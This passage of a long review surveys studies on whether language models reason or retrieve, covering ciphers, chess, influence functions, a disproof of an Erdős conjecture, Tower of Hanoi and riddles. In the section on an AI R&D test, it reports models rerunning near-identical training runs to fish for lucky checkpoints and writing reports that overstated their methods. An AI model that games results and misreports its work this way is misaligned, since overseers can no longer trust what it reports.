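A year later the same researchers repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1 (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*). o1-preview did much better than earlier models but was still sensitive to probability. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47 percent for the least probable answers to 92 percent for the most probable.

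The gap between common and rare tasks nearly closed. For example, o1 made acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 percent accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9 percent. A difference can be hard to detect when scores are this close to perfect, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with *i*, o1 was substantially better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. When the encoded messages were improbable, it was also better at decoding letters shifted by 13 places than by 12.

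OpenAI did not show users o1's chain of thought, but it reported how many tokens the model used. On the acronyms, o1 used far more tokens for second letters than for first letters, though its accuracy was nearly equal. One would expect this if o1 had a well-practised shortcut for the common version and had to work through the rare one step by step. But on three of the five pairs of tasks, the common and rare versions took almost the same number of tokens.

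McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways the sensitivity could persist after training for reasoning. Because o1 generates its chain of thought as text, a bias toward probable wording may cause errors at each step. If it also chooses between several chains, it may favour the one whose answer looks most plausible. In either case, the chain could contain a correct procedure that o1 carries out unreliably, so the results do not show that o1 lacked the procedure.

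### Chess positions nobody has played

Chess makes it possible to estimate familiarity without access to the training data. There are about 10⁴³ legal positions, but every game begins from the same one, and people have written about the usual openings for centuries. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, used this to make three sets of 500 positions:

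- *Opening positions* had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players.
- *Scrambled positions* came from playing ten random legal moves for each side. None was in the database, but they still looked somewhat like real games.
- *Random positions* came from putting the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. Most could hardly arise in a real game.

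The models received each position as a line of text and had to name the best move. The researchers used the chess program Stockfish to evaluate the position before and after the move, and scored the move by the value it lost in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, up to a limit of 1,000. An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000. The table gives results for two 2026-era models at their lowest reasoning settings.

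| | Gemini 3 Flash: average loss | Gemini 3 Flash: illegal moves | Claude Opus 4.6: average loss | Claude Opus 4.6: illegal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening positions | 14 | 0.2% | 35 | 2.2% |
| Scrambled positions | 207 | 8.2% | 434 | 17.0% |
| Random positions | 729 | 51.6% | 830 | 72.0% |

GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 showed the same pattern. On random positions, even their legal moves were no better than legal moves picked at random.

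Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their most robust evidence. The rules for moving a bishop are the same in every position, so a model that had learned them should not break them more often when the board looks odd, even if finding a *good* move there may take deeper calculation. This is a good argument, but random positions can begin with the player to move in check, which makes most moves illegal. In one such position, GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 both proposed moves that ignored the check. Claude's figure is also too high, because in 40 percent of the random positions the model started reasoning in text, against instructions, and reached the limit on answer length. Without these cases, it made illegal moves 54 percent of the time, still far above 2 percent.

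The differences in move quality are harder to interpret because the three sets of positions probably differ in difficulty as well as familiarity. Leela Chess Zero, a neural network that learned chess by playing against itself, had an average loss that ranged from 4 to 54 centipawns depending on the kind of position. The experiment also had no human comparison group.

These results count against both pure lookup and full structured computation. Gemini made legal moves in 92 percent of the scrambled positions, which were unlikely to be in its training data. At low reasoning settings, the models seem to have relied on patterns that work in positions resembling ordinary games.

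Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to moderate reduced its average loss by 77 percent on opening positions, 85 percent on scrambled ones and 65 percent on random ones. At moderate effort, it still lost an average of 299 centipawns per move on random positions, about the value of a bishop.

Pleiss and colleagues nevertheless conclude that chains of thought mainly amplify memorisation. They point out that the average loss on random positions was 16 times that on opening positions at minimal effort and 25 times at moderate effort. But the ratio grew because the loss on openings came close to zero, while the gap between the two losses shrank from roughly 800 centipawns to under 300.

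They also calculate that each thousand tokens of reasoning reduced the loss by an average of 22.5 percent on openings and only 3.8 percent on random positions. They divided the total improvement by the number of tokens, and GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens per opening position and 17,000 per random one. At 17,000 tokens, even perfect play would have reduced the loss by less than 6 percent per thousand tokens. The smaller figure is therefore weak evidence about whether the extra reasoning was retrieving memories or working out moves.

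### Tracing answers to training documents

Researchers who have access to the training data can ask which documents a given answer depends on. The direct way to find out would be to delete a document, train the model again and see whether the answer becomes less likely. Nobody can do this for millions of documents, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions:

influence of a document = −∇*f* ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*

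*L* is the model's prediction penalty on the document, and *f* is the log-probability of the answer. The gradient ∇*L* gives the change in the penalty for a small change in each weight. The minus sign is there because extra training on the document would move the weights in the direction that lowers the penalty. *H*, the Hessian, describes how sharply the penalty on the whole training set curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the changes that would most disturb the model's other predictions. Multiplying by ∇*f* then gives the effect on the answer. A score of 1 means that the document raises the answer's log-probability by 1.

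In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each of 5 million training documents influenced the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. A typical factual question asked for the tallest mountain in the world. The reasoning questions required the models to do simple arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, find the slope of a line between two points, or solve a linear equation, and the models wrote out their steps.

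If the models looked up their answers, the most influential documents should often contain them. Ruis and colleagues searched the top 500 documents for each question:

| Questions whose answer appeared in the top 500 documents | Factual | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 55% | 7.4% |
| Larger model | 30% | 0% |

For reasoning questions, many influential documents showed how to solve that type of problem. Documents that explained how to calculate a slope, in formulas or code, were among the 100 most influential for each of the 20 slope questions on the larger model. One was JavaScript code that finds the equation of a line through two points.

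A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers were different. Factual questions usually showed no such correlation. Similar wording might have produced the correlation, so the researchers repeated the analysis with questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning. The correlation mostly disappeared. Some of what remained seemed to come from how the steps were laid out.

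An answer cannot be influential if it is missing from the documents, so the researchers also looked for answers outside the top 500 documents. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents that contained the result of an individual step but had little influence. This is good evidence against lookup for arithmetic. For slopes and equations, they found only three such steps, so the absence of answers from the top documents is weaker evidence against lookup.

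Ruis and colleagues studied only a sample of the training data, 5 million documents, and they acknowledge that the models might depend on rare documents the sample missed, which would reverse their conclusion. They think this is unlikely, partly because the influential documents they found were so relevant, and partly because a model would hardly need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers. The method also leaves out the attention layers and the later stage of training on instructions. A retraining test supports the method: removing highly influential documents from a smaller training set reduced the model's accuracy more than removing documents at random.

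A model that has seen more demonstrations of a procedure will usually carry it out more reliably, so the frequency effects in ciphers are compatible with learning a procedure from examples. The learned procedure may still be incomplete, because a model could pick up either a general method or a set of partial rules from the same worked examples.

Researchers can also test the role of such examples by changing what a model learns first. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained models on abstract, structured data before ordinary language, code or mathematics. The early training helped the models learn from the ordinary data, which suggests that models can acquire reusable procedures from material with almost no factual content.

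### A problem nobody had solved

Unsolved problems are at the far end of the scale, because their answers cannot be in the training data. OpenAI (2026) announced on May 20 that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a plane.

Placing *n* points in a row, one unit apart, gives *n* − 1 pairs of points at that distance. Erdős showed that a suitably scaled square grid does a little better, with about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs for some constant *c*. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that this would be true of every arrangement. OpenAI's model found a family of arrangements, with ever larger numbers of points, that have at least *n*^(1 + ε) pairs for some fixed ε above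 zero. In mathematicians' later simplified version, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough to refute the conjecture because any fixed positive value would be.

Nine mathematicians checked the proof and commented on it. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, reports that the model generated the mathematics in one shot and that people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the presentation. Timothy Gowers, who runs a Cambridge group on automatic theorem proving, called it the first famous open problem, at least in his mathematical circles, that an AI had solved without human help.

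The disproof rules out retrieval of a stored answer. It also went against what most experts believed, so a model that only followed the majority view in its training text would have tried to prove the conjecture. Arul Shankar, who read the chain of thought, reports that the model spent most of it looking for a counterexample. The model went quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics, then worked methodically once it had found the crucial one.

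The proof doesn't show how the model produced the steps. Most of its ingredients were already in the literature. One can treat the points of Erdős's grid as numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. The model replaced these with more and more complicated number systems, and earlier mathematicians had shown that systems with the required properties exist. Someone who favours "approximate retrieval" could say that the model retrieved the ingredients and fitted them together. But a proof fails if any necessary step fails, so the model must have fitted them together very accurately or had some way to catch its mistakes.

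The mathematicians disagreed about how much originality the proof took. Gowers proposed measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. For this proof, the hints might begin with "look for a counterexample" and "take the best known construction and generalize it". He guessed that the list would be fairly short, and shorter than the one for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related problem. Shankar thought the proof showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Jacob Tsimerman, who had looked for a counterexample and failed, warned that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious. Melanie Matchett Wood believed that the same group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent a similar amount of time looking, though they would have had no particular reason to try.

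Wood also pointed out that one success does not show how often AI-generated proofs have been wrong. Daniel Litt added that the best autonomous results had come from running models on whole lists of problems, some of which they solved.

### Rediscovering an unseen method

A test with a target chosen in advance avoids this kind of selection. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one that the research group Epoch AI built around a recent paper. That paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a way of training language models in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper, to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model could use 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips but had no internet access.

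Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, or 35 percent without counting how much its method slowed training. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying earlier techniques. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their reports made the methods look newer and more effective than they were.

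The lack of a familiar answer may not fully explain this result, though on its own it looks like the steep fall that lookup and weak heuristics would produce on such a problem. Epoch also tested newer models whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method, but still fell short of the original result. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method and gave up after several disappointing experiments.

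If models that had probably seen the answer also fell short, Sol and Fable 5 cannot have fallen short only because the answer was missing from their training data. The task also required running long experiments and interpreting noisy results, and a model might be bad at either while reasoning well about geometry. The test covered only one technique, too, so it is better evidence of how well these models could carry out a research project in 2026 than of whether they reason.

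## Making puzzles longer

Researchers can also keep the rules of a problem fixed and raise the number of steps. The Tower of Hanoi suits this well. It has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *N* disks, one moves the top *N* − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then puts the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives a minimum of

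2^*N* − 1 moves

For ten disks this is 1,023 moves, and the rule for making them is the same as for three disks.

The way accuracy falls as puzzles get longer is weak evidence of whether a model uses structured computation or heuristics. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) takes as its central hypothesis that accuracy will decline gradually if a model uses structured computation and collapse if it uses heuristics. But a model that knows the method perfectly and gets each move right with probability 0.998 will solve the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks 78 percent of the time, eight disks 60 percent, nine disks 36 percent and ten disks 13 percent. This looks like a collapse on a graph, although the model's method has not changed. Researchers therefore need to look at where and how the errors occur.

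### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles:

- *Tower of Hanoi*, as described above.
- *Checker Jumping*, in which *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row must swap sides by sliding or jumping forward. It takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, or 24 for four checkers of each colour.
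- *River Crossing*, in which pairs of actors and agents share a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- *Blocks World*, in which the player rearranges stacks of lettered blocks by moving the top ones.

Shojaee and colleagues compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and DeepSeek-R1, with their counterparts that answer without a long chain of thought. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A program checked each move, and a solution with any illegal move counted as wrong.

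On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. The reasoning models at first wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but near the size where their accuracy reached zero, the chains became shorter, and most were far below the limit of 64,000 tokens. This shortening was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini.

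Shojaee and colleagues then put an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt. Following a procedure should take much less work than finding one, but accuracy did not improve and still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They concluded that the models have trouble carrying out logical steps as well as finding solutions.

Critics answered that the models had probably memorised this famous algorithm already, so supplying it gave them nothing new. In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues reported the same test on Checker Jumping, which is less familiar, and again found no improvement. This answers the critics less well than it seems to, because the pseudocode for Checker Jumping just tries every legal move and backs up at dead ends. It doesn't specify which move to make, so the model still has to do the whole search.

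### Output limits and impossible crossings

The most widely discussed reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short preprint by Alex Lawsen (2025). Lawsen had the main idea and ran the experiments, but credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen thought Claude deserved to be first author, but removed its name because the preprint site's rules did not allow it to be listed. Lawsen later corrected mistakes in the paper's token estimates and acknowledged that the budget was too small to run enough trials.

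Lawsen argued that the models ran into limits on the length of their answers. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for only 12 or 13 disks. Some models had also stopped early with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". But Lawsen accepts that most models collapsed before nine disks, and came to argue instead that they cut their answers short unnecessarily. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first illegal move usually came long before the end, at around the 100th of 1,023 moves for ten disks, so those answers did not fail because they were too long. They also removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

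When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one. This is poor evidence of reasoning, because that program appears in many textbooks.

The objection about River Crossing was right. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, and Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for failing to find one. They withdrew those cases but pointed out that the models mostly failed at three pairs, which can cross in 11 trips.

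Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks, so long answers were not the main problem, although mistakes could build up from one request to the next.

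On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the same model did far better than Apple's results suggest. It had little trouble with two-person boats, the size Shojaee and colleagues had used for three pairs. With a boat for four, it reliably took 100 pairs across. That version has an easy routine, in which one pair stays on the boat and ferries the others over one pair at a time, in 197 trips. The hardest case was five pairs with a boat for three, which has very few solutions. Apparently, a puzzle with a short answer that the model has to search for can be harder than one with a long, repetitive answer.

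*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test that avoids both of these flaws. Its program generates new problems for 44 kinds of task, checks that each has a solution, and keeps the expected answer to at most 85 percent of the model's output limit. A model limited to 32,000 tokens, for example, gets puzzles with at most eight disks. Accuracy across the 101 models tested still dropped sharply on harder kinds of problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56 percent on the hardest group and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 27 percent. Output limits and impossible puzzles therefore cannot explain all such failures.

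### How small errors add up

Lawsen also set out a calculation that critics of language models have long used. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and a single error spoils the answer, it completes *T* tokens correctly with probability

*p*^*T*

Writing out the solution to a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes roughly 10,000 tokens. If the model gets each token right with probability *p* = 0.9999, the probability of a perfect solution is about 37 percent. With *p* = 0.999, it is below 0.005 percent. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them.

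Shojaee and colleagues replied that unlucky token sampling did not cause the collapse. When they made DeepSeek-R1 always output its most probable token, it collapsed at eight disks. With the usual random sampling, it still solved 18 percent of the eight-disk puzzles. This rules out unlucky sampling as the main cause, but the most probable token can also be wrong.

The positions of the errors are better evidence against a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. If its success rate was 94 percent, it made a mistake on about 0.2 percent of moves. At that rate, it should have solved the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, 60 percent of the time, and the first error in failed attempts should have come near move 117 on average. But it almost never solved the eight-disk puzzle, and its first error typically came around move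 40 or 50. The model must have made more mistakes per move when the puzzle was larger.

This could happen even if the method stays the same. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suggest that attention always picks up a little information from irrelevant tokens. Longer tasks contain more of these, the small deviations add up, and the model outputs a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong. When there are two such directions, the formula reduces to

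accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (*r* × *c*²))

where *c* is the length of the task. The table compares this with independent errors, using *r* = 0.00001 and an independent error rate chosen so that the two agree at length 300.

| Length of task | Independent errors | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88% | 100% |
| 300 | 67% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 10% |

If errors accumulate, accuracy stays near-perfect and then falls steeply as puzzles get longer, much like the collapse in Apple's results. Raju and Netrapalli tested the full formula on eight tasks with DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models. In their version of Tower of Hanoi, the disks had randomly ordered labels, so a memorised solution would not fit. The prompt also gave a rule for which disk to move at each step. Accuracy still collapsed on long sequences, and it followed their curve closely. They found that assuming independent errors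 fitted their data poorly.

Other mechanisms could produce a similar curve, so the fit alone does not prove the explanation. Raju and Netrapalli's results on multiplication support it more directly. When prompted to label each digit with its place in the number, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt, as expected if the model had been attending to the wrong digits. The formula failed completely for Pro on ordinary addition but worked when the prompt prescribed a procedure. They suspect that Pro had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths, which would be evidence against its using a single general algorithm for addition.

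Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested models on a task that requires no planning. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but when they did not write out their reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs by the 15th step.

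The researchers then edited the conversation so that some of the model's earlier totals were wrong. The more wrong totals there were, the more often the model made a new mistake, even though the scoring only required it to add correctly to its previous total. A program that adds would not behave like this, but a text predictor might, because a passage full of mistakes usually continues with more of them. Using a larger model did not reduce the effect, but reasoning models did not show it. Reasoning models could also complete many more steps in a single answer. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

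### Checking strings against a grammar

A model may also stop using a method when a problem gets long. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented grammars, which are lists of rules for replacing symbols. For example, S may become A B, A may become "t43" and B may become "t51". This grammar generates "t43 t51" but not "t51 t43". The model receives a grammar and a string and has to decide whether the grammar generates the string. The researchers created 200 random grammars that no model could have seen before. Some had several hundred rules, and the strings had up to 50 symbols.

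The experiment covered eight models in April and May 2025. Guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 70 percent, and o4-mini got 59. Accuracy fell steadily as the grammars grew, and every model was close to guessing when the grammars had nearly 500 rules for combining symbols. Accuracy also fell as strings got longer, most steeply somewhere between 5 and 15 symbols.

The models' written reasoning suggests why. On short strings, the GPT-4.1 models often tried to derive the string from the rules, which is a valid method. On longer ones, they increasingly guessed from features such as the string's length. GPT-5 sorted the responses into these two types, and the researchers checked its classifications. The written reasoning may not reflect how the models produce their answers, but its length also points to a change of method. Standard algorithms need about eight times as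 much work when the string doubles in length, but as the strings got longer, the models' chains of thought grew only to around a tenth of the permitted length and then became shorter.

The chains of thought of o3 and o4-mini are hidden, like o1's, but their token counts followed the same pattern. Petty and colleagues call this pattern "quiet quitting". It is stronger evidence of heuristics than a collapse in accuracy, because it shows the same model using a valid, structured method on short strings but replacing it on long ones with cues that don't follow the rules.

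### Models since GPT-5.5

Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that "Modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue." He gave no figures and said it would be interesting to revisit the experiments.

The 2026 tests do not settle whether he is right. Utsho and colleagues report sharp collapses on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, but the newest OpenAI model they used was GPT-5 Pro, which came before GPT-5.5. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that two leading models got 1 percent right on the deepest logic circuits unaided, and 88 percent when they could write and run code.

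*ExeWorldBench* (2026) tested newer models by having them write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event causes the next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the latter working in Anthropic's coding tool, scored about a fifth as high on scenes with 13 steps as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra declined much less when it worked through OpenAI's own coding tool. These scenes require a grasp of mechanics as well as reliable execution, so the decline does not directly contradict Bubeck, but it does show that long sequences still cause trouble for models released after GPT-5.5.

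Bubeck's claim is plausible if it means that newer models no longer cut their reasoning short on puzzles of the size Apple used. Any model that sometimes makes errors it doesn't correct will still fail on a long enough puzzle, so the claim cannot mean that newer models will never collapse.

### Knowing a method and carrying it out

Mistakes in carrying out a long procedure are weak evidence of not knowing it. Utsho and colleagues make a mistake in their own paper when solving the puzzle of measuring out 4 litres with a 3-litre and a 5-litre jug. Their solution stops one pour too early, with 2 litres in the smaller jug and 5 in the larger, but nobody would conclude from this that they don't understand the puzzle.

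In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a model that correctly follows a supplied rule for many moves, on disks with unfamiliar labels, is doing more than repeating a stored solution, even if it later makes a mistake. Researchers can look for what went wrong by having the model write each move and the resulting position, as *LEAD* (2026) does. A bad move from a correctly recorded position suggests a problem with the method, while a good move followed by a wrongly recorded position is an execution error.

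The failures on River Crossing with three pairs are harder to blame on length, because the solution has only 11 trips and the models Apple tested went wrong as early as the fourth. Errors this early are better evidence that the models lacked a general way to search under constraints. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the puzzle was rare in the training data, which would fit with the models relying on heuristics learned from examples.

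Kambhampati thinks that models mostly do not learn the algorithm, and that newer ones can follow steps for longer because they have trained on more examples. But a model that had learned the algorithm and made fewer mistakes would also produce longer runs of correct steps. For practical purposes, the error rate may matter more than whether the model has learned the algorithm. Tal Linzen, one of the researchers behind RELIC, wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

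## Giving people and models the same problems

People also lose track of long procedures, misapply unfamiliar rules and fall for irrelevant details. A model's mistake is therefore weaker evidence against reasoning when a reasoner would often make it too. Suppose a model relying on heuristics would miss a certain question 60 percent of the time. That is 30 times as often as a reasoner who would miss it 2 percent of the time, but only 1.5 times as often as one who would miss it 40 percent of the time, so a miss is much stronger evidence of heuristics in the first case.

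Researchers usually test people to estimate how often a reasoner would make mistakes. The estimate is imperfect because people don't always reason, and a person may miss a question by relying on a heuristic. Human mistakes therefore show that a system able to reason can still fail a question, but not that it was reasoning when it failed.

### What makes a comparison fair

In 2022, Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people outperformed language models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, where a verb has to agree with a distant noun. Millière and Rathkopf point out that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models got the test sentences with no introduction. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had been tested on.

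*A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* lists three conditions that Chaz Firestone proposed for comparing humans and machines: limit machines like humans, limit humans like machines, and adapt the task to each. The third can conflict with giving both the same materials. For example, people find a coloured grid easiest to read as a picture, while many language models do better with a list of numbers.

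The answer key can also be unfair. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports giving 117 people questions from nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, morality and other people's beliefs. On average, people agreed with the official answers only 69.7 percent of the time. On questions about whether a remark was supportive, they agreed 45 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. A model that answered as most people do would lose marks on these tests. Ying and colleagues recommend measuring how human-like a model is by comparing its answers with people's actual answers, though this makes less sense for arithmetic, where most people can be wrong.

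### Logic and believable conclusions

Suppose that all students read, and that some people who read write essays. It does not follow that some students write essays, since the essay writers might all be non-students. Many people accept the argument anyway. They are much less likely to accept it if "write essays" becomes "are professors", although the logic is the same. Psychologists call this a content effect.

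In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) compared people with models such as PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. They wrote new problems that the models could not have seen and gave both groups closely matched instructions. Both groups judged the arguments more accurately when the logically correct answer agreed with what they believed.

Lampinen and colleagues also used the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. To check the rule, you have to turn over D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break it. People often choose D and 3 instead. They tend to do better when the cards stand for customers in a bar and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. In this study, people and three of the five models did significantly better with realistic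 rules than with arbitrary ones. The researchers suspected that people had not tried hard enough, so they offered 360 more people a £0.50 bonus for a correct answer, but accuracy did not change significantly.

People and models made somewhat different mistakes, however. People more often chose the two cards named in the rule, while models more often chose a card like F, which is not named in the rule. This difference partly depended on how the researchers scored the models' answers, but the advantage of believable content remained under other scoring methods.

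Content effects are much weaker in some later models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports accuracy on arguments whose logic agrees or conflicts with common belief:

| Percent correct | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3 | 58.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2 | 98.4 |
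| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | 98.6 |

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the cause in the hidden states of Qwen and Gemma models. They took the average hidden state when a model was about to answer "valid" and subtracted the average when it was about to answer "invalid" to get a direction for validity. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, using true and false statements. The two directions were similar, and adding the plausibility direction to the hidden states could make a model change its verdict on whether an argument was valid.

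Writing out the reasoning nearly removed the bias. Qwen3-14B's average advantage on arguments whose logic agreed with belief fell from 21.3 to 1.4 percentage points. The model could therefore separate logic from belief when it wrote out its reasoning, much as a person may accept a bad argument at first and reject it on reflection.

### Everyday cause and effect

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, went further and argued that people's everyday reasoning is also largely pattern matching. They tested 142 people and 46 models on 433 short scenarios. In one, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the task is to choose whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Both people and models usually chose "warmer", correctly. When the soup was on the table instead, the intended answer was "colder", but both still often chose "warmer".

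Another scenario puts a painting north of Ali, who then turns around. The painting is still to the north, but people were right only 58 percent of the time on questions about compass directions and nearby objects. They were right 64 percent of the time when the object was distant, such as a city. Someone who applied a general rule about compass directions would not be affected by how far away the object was.

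People got 71 percent of the questions right. DeepSeek-R1 got 90 percent and GPT-5.2 got 87, but their answers were less like people's because they avoided many of the mistakes that people often made. The closest match was gemma-4-12b, a small Google model that got 61 percent. Across 22 groups of questions, sorted by type and wording, the correlation between human accuracy and Gemma's preference for the right answer was 0.89.

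The human errors were not just lapses of attention. When people in a second group got a question wrong and saw it again later in the session, they tended to repeat the mistake, and some wrote justifications for it.

Studdiford and Lupyan then looked at attention heads, the units within an attention step that each gather their own information from earlier tokens. (They also call these neurons.) For each scenario, they wrote three versions with a change of structure that altered the right answer, such as "south" for "north". Three others had a change of content that should not matter, such as "mountain" for "painting". They copied one head's activity from a changed version into the model's run on the original, a technique called activation patching, and measured the effect on

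*z*(right answer) − *z*(wrong answer)

where *z* is the score the model gives to an answer. A head is content-sensitive if swapping the painting for a mountain has more effect through it than swapping north for south. If the reverse is true, it is structure-sensitive.

The researchers found both kinds of head, then set the output of selected heads to zero. Removing the most content-sensitive heads quickly made Gemma's answers less like people's. Removing the most structure-sensitive heads had less effect than removing heads at random. The top 15 models showed the same overall pattern.

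Studdiford and Lupyan infer that Gemma resembles people because it matches patterns, and that people probably do something similar. They think this is a sensible way to handle everyday situations, where details usually matter. They accept that people and language models may also have abstract models of the world. After all, a person who says that the painting is now to the south can stop and notice the mistake.

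The evidence about Gemma is suggestive, but removing the content-sensitive heads also lowered its accuracy more than removing random heads did. Content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, so without them the model may not represent which objects a scenario is about, which would disrupt almost any method of answering.

Some of the details meant to be irrelevant may also be relevant. In a follow-up test, 79 percent of people said that coffee on a table would get colder after Ali turned on the stove, but fewer than 1 percent said the same of stew. People often heat stew on a stove, so a reader might reasonably guess that Ali was about to do that, which would be a fairly sophisticated inference about Ali's intentions. The compass questions are better evidence of pattern matching, because no plausible guess about Ali would justify answering that the painting is to the south.

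### Plain questions that look like riddles

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and 100 people on 30 pairs of riddles. Each pair consisted of a riddle and a version altered so that there was nothing left to explain. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The usual explanation is that Sunday is the name of the horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday.

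| Percent correct | Real riddles | Plain questions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9 | 50.7 | 67.9 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 | 65.8 |

The models and people had nearly equal overall scores but failed on different kinds of question. On the plain questions, 90.8 percent of the models' errors came from answering as if there were a trick, while on the riddles, 57.6 percent of people's errors came from taking the question literally.

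To check for memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40 percent of each riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43 percent of the riddles almost exactly, and the models that remembered more riddles also solved more. Models did better on riddles they had memorised well, but worse on the plain versions of the same riddles. This is strong evidence that they were recalling answers, since memorising a riddle should not make its plain version harder to solve.

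The comparison with people is less convincing. The models had to give an answer and a one-sentence explanation with their reasoning modes off, while people had pen, paper and unlimited time. The researchers also discarded the few trials in which someone already knew the item, so people in the remaining trials had no remembered answer to mislead them. People who knew the riddles by heart would have been a better match for the models, and might have made more of the same mistakes.

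The failure was not universal, either. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised that the plain questions had no trick and scored 91 percent overall.

### Correct answers from unintended rules

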